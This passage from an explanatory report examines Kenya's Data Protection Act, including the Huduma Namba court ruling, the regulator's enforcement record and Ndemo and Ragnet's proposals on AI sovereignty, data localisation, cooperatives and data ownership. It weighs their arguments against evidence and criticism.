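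The act kept a narrower power of data localisation in section 50, which lets the minister order that certain kinds of processing take place only on servers in Kenya, to protect the state's strategic interests or its revenue. The regulator, the ODPC, has emphasised openness to foreign partners. Its *Data without Borders* (2026) presents the act as a way for Kenya to join international data flows and attract investment and trade. Ndemo took up data ownership in *AI sovereignty in Kenya* (2025), written with Ragnet.

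### The Huduma Namba ruling

The first big test of the act involved the identity scheme that Ndemo's taskforce had wanted to build on. Parliament had given the scheme a legal basis in 2018, and officials collected personal and biometric data across the country in early 2019. In January 2020 the High Court ruled that collecting DNA and GPS coordinates was unconstitutional. It required the government to wait until the Data Protection Act was in operation and a regulatory framework was in place before processing the other data.

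On 18 November 2020, Fred Matiang'i, by then interior minister, announced the rollout of Huduma cards. The Katiba Institute, which works to implement the constitution, and the legal scholar Yash Pal Ghai went to court because the government had not carried out an impact assessment.

In *Republic v Mucheru* (2021), the government argued before the High Court of Kenya that the duty to assess could not apply to data collected before the act existed. Justice Ngaah rejected this argument. He reasoned that the right to privacy came from Article 31 of the constitution and had bound the state all along. The act only gave effect to that right, so applying the act to earlier collection imposed no new burden. In his view, the state had "put the cart before the horse" by collecting the data before legislating.

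He quashed the rollout on 14 October 2021 and ordered an impact assessment before any further processing or issue of cards. According to The Standard's *Why Kenyans should protect their public and personal data*, registration stopped, and in 2023 officials consulted religious, business and civic groups on a new identity system.

The Data Commissioner, Immaculate Kassait, took part in the case as an interested party and objected that the applicants should have complained to her office first. The judge agreed about Ghai, because his data was at stake, but let the Katiba Institute proceed because an organisation could not use that complaints procedure.

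### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

Kassait's office has since become much busier. In a column, Mwanaspoti's *How data protection aids Kenya's digital transformation agenda*, she gave its record as of January 2026:

| Action | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaints received | more than 9,000 |
| Formal determinations | more than 300 |
| Compensation orders | 184 |
| Enforcement notices | 134 |
| Cases settled through alternative dispute resolution | more than 80 |
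| Penalty notices | 20 |

The figures are the regulator's own, and Kassait offered them as proof that the rules "have teeth". The compensation orders are good evidence that some people get a remedy, but only about one formal determination was made for every 30 complaints. Some of the other complaints may have been trivial, outside the act or still pending, so this ratio is not a failure rate. Kassait did not explain what happened to them, or separate cases against companies from cases against public bodies. The fines are also modest for a large firm, because the act caps them at five million shillings or 1% of annual turnover, whichever is lower.

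In an independent study, *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria*, Juma and Faturoti (2025) found measurable progress in Kenya, but argued that the regulator needs more autonomy and technical capacity, and that the public needs to know more about its rights. Technical capacity will matter more as the regulator has to examine AI models as well as lenders' contact lists.

The act has been least effective against the state. *Freedom on the Net 2020* (Freedom House, 2020) warned that the act's broad exemptions authorise government access to data, and *The Evolution of Privacy and Data Protection in Kenya* (Laibuta, 2024) notes that several national security laws still limit privacy. The government has also tried to give the tax authority more access to personal data. *Finance Bill 2025 risks eroding data privacy* (Nerima, 2025) reports that the 2024 finance bill proposed exempting the authority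 from the act. The 2025 bill proposed repealing a rule that stops the authority from forcing taxpayers to hand over personal data gathered in the course of business.

A 2019 petition posed a different threat by challenging the whole act as unconstitutional. The petition was still before the courts in September 2024, when Amnesty Kenya's *Resist Attempts to Clip Data Protection Commissioner's Powers* questioned whether the case served the public.

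The most serious allegations concern the police and intelligence services. Amnesty Kenya's *Public Trust in Data Governance Is Crucial for Kenya's Digital Future*, from January 2026, accuses them of repeatedly violating privacy rights over the previous two years to target protesters, journalists and political opponents. Officers searched the activist Boniface Mwangi's premises and took devices without a court order, and four film producers detained in May 2025 allege that police put surveillance software on their devices. Thousands of arrested protesters have had their charges dropped, but many fear that their fingerprints are still in the police crime database. Amnesty warns that unless the police delete the fingerprints, these people won't be able to get the certificate of good conduct they need for jobs, visas and passports.

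## Local ownership of data for AI, 2020 to 2026

In February 2022, Ndemo and Aaron Thegeya, an economist and computer scientist, proposed rules for controlling African data in *A Data Governance Framework for Africa* (Ndemo and Thegeya, 2022). A version of the paper became a chapter of *Data Governance and Policy in Africa* (Ndemo, Ndung'u and colleagues, 2023), a book that Ndemo edited with three economists.

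Ndemo still wanted data to be open. In the preface, which he signed alone, he complained, much as he had in 2012, that people often could not get data that governments had collected with public money. But he was now also concerned about what happens to data after it is collected. He warned that organisations could pass on information about people without their knowledge, and he called for a continental framework to govern data flows across borders.

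### A single African market for data

Ndemo and Thegeya wanted a single market in which people across Africa could create, use and reuse data. Each country would sort its data into public and private, set rules for each, and choose public datasets to share with other countries for purposes such as food security or trade. A continental framework would link the national ones. They proposed nine principles:

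- leave room for innovation and experiment
- hold everyone who handles data accountable
- set standards for accuracy and quality
- standardise data so that different systems can combine it
- be transparent about how organisations use data
- give all users equitable access to public data
- keep the cost of compliance low
- promote competition in the use of data
- share data outside Africa only in full compliance with the African rules

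They argued for sharing data on economic grounds. Data is non-rival, so one company's use of it leaves just as much for others. But a company can shut others out, and may hoard data to protect its market position even when wider use would help the economy. They cited Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2020), who found that sharing data made both companies and public bodies in China's AI industry more productive. However, the study used procurement contracts, so it is better evidence for sharing data with chosen suppliers than for publishing it to everyone.

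Ndemo and Thegeya were undecided on data localisation. They wrote that keeping data in one country could improve privacy and security but could also slow the cross-border flows that their single market needed.

Another chapter, by Ndemo and Ben Mkalama of the University of Nairobi, came closer to an argument about ownership. They warned that developing economies could become "mere originators of raw data to global platforms" and then have to pay for the intelligence others extract from that data.

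### The 2025 essay

In September 2025, Ndemo made this worry the focus of a Brookings Institution essay he wrote with Marine Ragnet, a researcher at New York University. He was an ambassador by then, but Brookings published the essay as his and Ragnet's own view. Ndemo and Ragnet called for AI sovereignty, meaning a country's ability to build, run and govern AI for its own purposes without depending on foreign firms.

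They argued that existing AI systems often have foreign values "embedded in their code" and so will never work seamlessly in Kenya. They gave no example, and an AI system's values come more from its training data and its developers' choices about which answers to reward than from its code. Ndemo's taskforce had more carefully described the problem in 2019 as one of foreign training data. "Never" is also too strong, since African Business' *Building AI on African terms* describes start-ups that use ChatGPT and DeepSeek to build legal, health and education services for African conditions.

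Their other complaint was that foreign companies often control and profit from the data that Kenyans generate, which they called "digital colonization". In farming, for example, hundreds of thousands of smallholders supply data to digital platforms, where lenders, insurers and others can use it, and the farmers then have to pay for the resulting advice, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Digital Colonialism Threatens Kenya's Silicon Savannah*. *Ethical AI Development in Kenya*, by the Kenyan research centre CIPIT, says that local contractors also take people's data at little or no cost. Kenyan ownership of a platform would therefore not by itself give farmers a say over their data.

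### Cooperatives, royalties and assessments

A data cooperative might give people more bargaining power over their data. Suppose 10,000 maize farmers pool their soil and harvest records and elect a board. A company that wants to train a forecasting model on those records must negotiate with the board over the price and the permitted uses. A farmer acting alone has almost no bargaining power, because the company can turn to the neighbours, whose records may also reveal much about that farmer's land. Ndemo and Thegeya had noted this last problem in a different setting, where a teenager who shares data can expose the preferences of friends who never agreed to share theirs.

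Under benefit sharing, some of the money that companies make from data goes back to the people who supplied it. Ndemo and Ragnet asked for "fair value" but did not say how to calculate or collect it. *Health data is Kenya's new land*, an opinion piece in The Standard, has a more detailed plan. Developers would register each Kenyan dataset with the Data Commissioner and attach an identifier that stays with it in every product. Once a product's revenue passed a threshold, a percentage would go to a national fund for the communities that supplied the data and for public services.

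The weak point is tracing revenue back to data. Training blends many datasets, so nobody can easily say how much of a model's revenue is due to Kenyan hospital records. The identifier works only if developers keep honest records and let Kenya inspect them. Ndemo and Ragnet also left open who could join a cooperative and what would happen if a member withdrew after a company had trained its model.

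They wanted algorithmic impact assessments for high-risk AI. The Data Protection Act already requires an assessment of risky uses of personal data, but an algorithmic assessment would look at how well the model works and whom its mistakes hurt. The Social Health Authority, for example, would have had to compare its model's predictions with the real incomes of poor households before billing anyone. The essay does not define "high-risk" or specify who would carry out the assessment or what would happen if a system failed.

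They wrote that the "unchecked enforcement powers" of the Data Commissioner's office "must be revised to enforce citizens' rights better". This is ambiguous, and the two readings would lead to different laws. "Unchecked" suggests that the office has too much power, but the rest of the sentence suggests that it does too little for citizens.

Ndemo and Ragnet gave only one sentence to public AI registries, cooperative infrastructure and data commons. A registry would presumably list the AI systems in use, so people could find out which ones affect them. A data commons is a shared pool of data that anyone may use on agreed terms, such as contributing corrections. They did not say who would run or pay for a registry or a commons.

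### Local storage and control

Ndemo and Ragnet were firmer about localisation than Ndemo and Thegeya had been. They said that keeping sensitive health, financial and government data inside Kenya was critical for national security.

Asked in November 2026 whether Kenya had enough control over data held by foreign companies, Immaculate Kassait, the outgoing Data Commissioner, answered "yes and no", according to allAfrica's *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure* (2026). She said Kenya had policies, but negotiations with multinationals were "lopsided". She asked "what conversation can you possibly have" if a country has no cloud and relies on others' infrastructure.

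In March 2026 three companies launched Servernah Cloud at a data centre in Nairobi, as Maziga (2026) reported in *Servernah Cloud and AI platform launched to support African tech innovations*. Atlancis provides the cloud platform, EverseTech the AI services and iXAfrica the data centre. Njaaga (2026), in *Tech firms launch country first sovereign cloud to protect sensitive data*, called Servernah Kenya's first sovereign-hosted cloud and AI platform. That claim is probably marketing, since Communications Africa's *Is Kenya ready for Zadara AI cloud* describes another "sovereign AI cloud" at an iXAfrica site in Nairobi.

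The Servernah platform gives a Kenyan bank some control over its customers' records, because they stay where a Kenyan court can enforce an order to correct or delete them. If the bank runs a downloadable model, such as one of DeepSeek's, the records need not leave the building. But the platform runs on chips from the American company Nvidia (TechAfrica News, 2025), and neither the bank nor Kenya decides how DeepSeek trains its next model. The records also leave Kenya if the bank's staff paste them into ChatGPT.

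A data centre can also change owners while the data stays in it. The private equity firm Helios announced it had acquired a majority stake in iXAfrica, subject to closing conditions, according to Africa Private Equity News' *Helios announces African data centre investments*.

Other facilities in Nairobi have closer foreign ties. In September, allAfrica's *New NBO2 Data Centre Strengthens Kenya's Bid* (2026) reported the launch of a data centre operated by the American company Digital Realty. Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government* reports that Oracle, also American, plans to open a cloud region in partnership with iXAfrica. US law allows the authorities to demand data that American cloud providers control, even if it is stored abroad. An American court could therefore order Oracle to hand over hospital records stored on its machines in Nairobi, even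 if storing them there complied with a Kenyan localisation rule.

The main objection in African Business is that storing data locally does little for sovereignty if foreign firms control the systems that process it and make money from it. Localisation has even created business for foreign suppliers, such as Huawei, that sell "sovereign" data centres. But the article accepts localisation for sensitive government, security and health data, which is close to what Ndemo and Ragnet proposed.

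Their reply to such criticism was that AI sovereignty is not isolationism, and that foreign capital and partnerships would still be valuable as long as there was a baseline of domestic ownership, inclusivity and sustainability. That answers the charge that they want to cut Kenya off, but they did not say which parts of the technology Kenyans must own. *Rethinking Digital Sovereignty*, from the Oxford School of Global and Area Studies, raises the harder objection that skills, infrastructure and regulation, which make up most of the essay's remedies, do not by themselves change who holds power in the technology economy.

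A more modest case for local infrastructure is that it gives Kenya an alternative when a foreign company offers bad terms. Eight months after the private platform Servernah launched, Kassait was still calling negotiations lopsided, so one such platform was evidently not enough.

Ndemo and Ragnet also wanted Kenya to bargain together with its neighbours, so that a company could not go to whichever country asked for least. ACTS's *Data was never free* argues that Africa has unusual leverage now because AI companies need its markets and its varied data. Progress is slow. According to Whitehead's *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (2026), ministers were considering a draft AI strategy for the Community in November 2026. Kenya had still not ratified the Malabo Convention, the African Union's treaty on cybersecurity and personal data, and Kassait listed ratification as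 still to be done.

National localisation could even hinder the single market that Ndemo and Thegeya wanted, because little of the most valuable data will reach it if every country keeps its health and financial records at home. A rule that kept such records within the region would fit both aims better.

### What localisation costs

A lender that uses a foreign cloud would have to rent space in Nairobi, move its records and give up any tools that its provider offers only elsewhere. If it also lends in Uganda and Tanzania, and both countries adopt the same rule, it would need three systems, one in each country.

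A January 2026 study by the ODPC, Kassait's office, provides some indirect evidence on the size of such costs, though it modelled freer transfers rather than a localisation rule. The ODPC estimated that stronger data protection at home could raise Kenya's GDP by 1% to 2.5%, and that easier transfers abroad as well would bring the gain to between 2.5% and 5%. These figures, which the study compares with Argentina's experience, are rough, and the estimate of new jobs ranges from 23,000 to 412,000 a year. The German government and the European Union, whose companies would benefit from easier transfers, paid for the study.

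Interviewees in the same report say that smaller firms stay "under the radar" because compliance is expensive, and that companies working in several countries hire whole departments to deal with the different rules. The Association for Competitive Technology, an industry group that opposes localisation, points out that the government itself recognises in its draft data policy that uniform rules burden small businesses most.

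Daniel Njuguna, the head of Atlancis, said at Servernah's launch that every cloud service Kenyans buy abroad is a job lost to the continent. But Atlancis sells the local alternative, and it would gain at customers' expense if a rule forced them to pay more for hosting.

Ndemo and Ragnet would localise only sensitive data, so a shop could still store its stock list abroad. But they included financial data, and finance is where Kenya's digital firms are strongest. Ndemo and Mkalama cite an estimate that M-Pesa transactions were equivalent to 44% of GDP by 2017. Ndemo and Ragnet don't specify whether lenders could also hold the data abroad, and the cost would depend on this. Keeping a copy in Kenya is fairly cheap, but a ban on data leaving the country would stop lenders from using foreign systems to process it.

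### Who owns data about a person?

Ndemo and Ragnet wanted people to "reclaim their digital footprint". The Data Protection Act gives people rights over data about them, but those rights are not ownership, and ownership is hard to apply to data. The record of a mobile payment describes both the sender and the recipient, and the operator needs it to keep its accounts. A woman who sells a cow no longer has it, but if she sells her medical history she still has it, and the buyer can pass copies to others.

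Ndemo and Thegeya did not choose between a system in which a central authority enforces the rules on data sharing and one in which individuals decide what to share. They also cited an experiment by Vidal and Medine (2019) in which 64% of low-income Kenyan participants chose a financial product with more privacy even though it cost 10% more. People evidently value control over their data, but the poorest will have the least control if people have to pay for it.

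Kassait focused on companies that collect data for one purpose and then use it to train AI. "Did they tell the data subject that the data will be repurposed?" she asked. A regulator can enforce limits on repurposing without deciding who owns the data. She also warned against treating people as a commodity.

Kenya's government has been moving towards a kind of state ownership of data. *Government Moves to Strengthen Kenya's Data Governance Framework* (Tamim and Mukasia) reports that in February 2026 the ICT ministry's principal secretary described data as one of the country's most strategic national assets. In late May the ministry published a draft policy for a marketplace of at least 1,000 anonymised public datasets, partly to raise revenue, according to *Kenya Seeks to Monetize Public Data While Preserving Privacy Protections* (Njoya, 2026).

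The Atlantic Council's *Kenya wants to monetize its data. But at what cost?* points out that the draft does not specify how the state would set prices or who would decide that a dataset is anonymous enough to sell. It is also unclear whether people who gave information to get a public service have agreed to its sale. The treasury could profit from the data while the people it describes still have no say.

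### Openness against ownership

The marketplace would also partly reverse what Ndemo did in 2011. He had objected when agencies treated public data as their own. If the state sells its data, a large foreign company can afford it but a Kenyan student may not be able to. Both could use the data if it were free, but the foreign company would probably earn more from it because it has more computing power.

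Ndemo and Ragnet did not mention open government data, so they did not resolve this. Two of Ndemo and Thegeya's principles are in tension, because they wanted all users to have equitable access to public data but no data to be shared outside Africa except under African rules. A government can't check which rules people follow after they download data from an open website. The two principles are compatible if the second covers only restricted data, but Ndemo and Thegeya did not say that it does.

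The conflict matters less for ordinary statistics than for scarce data that foreign developers cannot get elsewhere. Kenyans still have a census table after a foreign company trains a model on it. Kenya also gives up little bargaining power by publishing such statistics, since much of what the portal held was already available elsewhere.

Ndemo still seems to see a place for both open data and local ownership. While he was ambassador, he gave an undated interview for the Data Talks podcast, World Data Lab's *Building Digital Africa*. The episode notes list open data and Africa's chance to leapfrog in AI among the topics, but not data ownership. Such short notes are weak evidence of what he said.

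### Illustration: four datasets

Ndemo and his co-authors did not work through particular datasets. The table applies their ideas to four invented examples.

| Dataset | Main concern | Rule that fits | What a foreign AI company could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census table of households by county | Very small groups may be identifiable | Open publication | Download it and train on it for free |
| A trader's mobile-money record | It reveals her income and contacts | Data protection, with a right to move the record | Use it only on a lawful ground, such as her consent |
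| A hospital file | It reveals illness and is hard to anonymise | Storage in Kenya, with controlled access | Train a model inside the hospital's system and take out only approved results |
| A collection of Swahili speech | Voices are recognisable, and the value comes from having many speakers | A data cooperative | Buy a licence on the speakers' terms |

The statistics bureau can publish the census table once it has merged any group small enough to identify a family. Data localisation would achieve nothing here, because the bureau is publishing the table so that everyone can have a copy.

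If the trader uses M-Pesa, a Kenyan company, Safaricom, already holds her record, but rival lenders can't see it. A right to send the record to a lender of her choice, in a usable format, would help her more than a rule about where the servers are. The essay focuses on foreign companies and doesn't address this problem. The 2023 book lists Safaricom among the organisations that Ndemo served as an adviser or board member, though nothing suggests that this influenced the essay.

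The case for localisation is strongest for the hospital file. Removing names is not enough to protect patients' identities, since researchers once identified the medical records of a governor of Massachusetts in supposedly anonymous data. Kenyan courts have blocked a plan to share anonymised health data with the United States in connection with aid, according to the Atlantic Council. Keeping the file in Kenya would let the hospital supervise each use, but the hospital would need staff who can check, before a trained model leaves, that it does not reveal patients' details.

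The speakers in the Swahili collection could let companies use their recordings to build speech recognition but not to imitate their voices. They could license the recordings cheaply to Kenyan start-ups and charge foreign companies a royalty. Their bargaining power would be limited, because a company can collect Swahili from broadcasts and online videos instead. They could charge only for what those sources lack, such as clear consent, accurate transcripts and speakers with rural accents.
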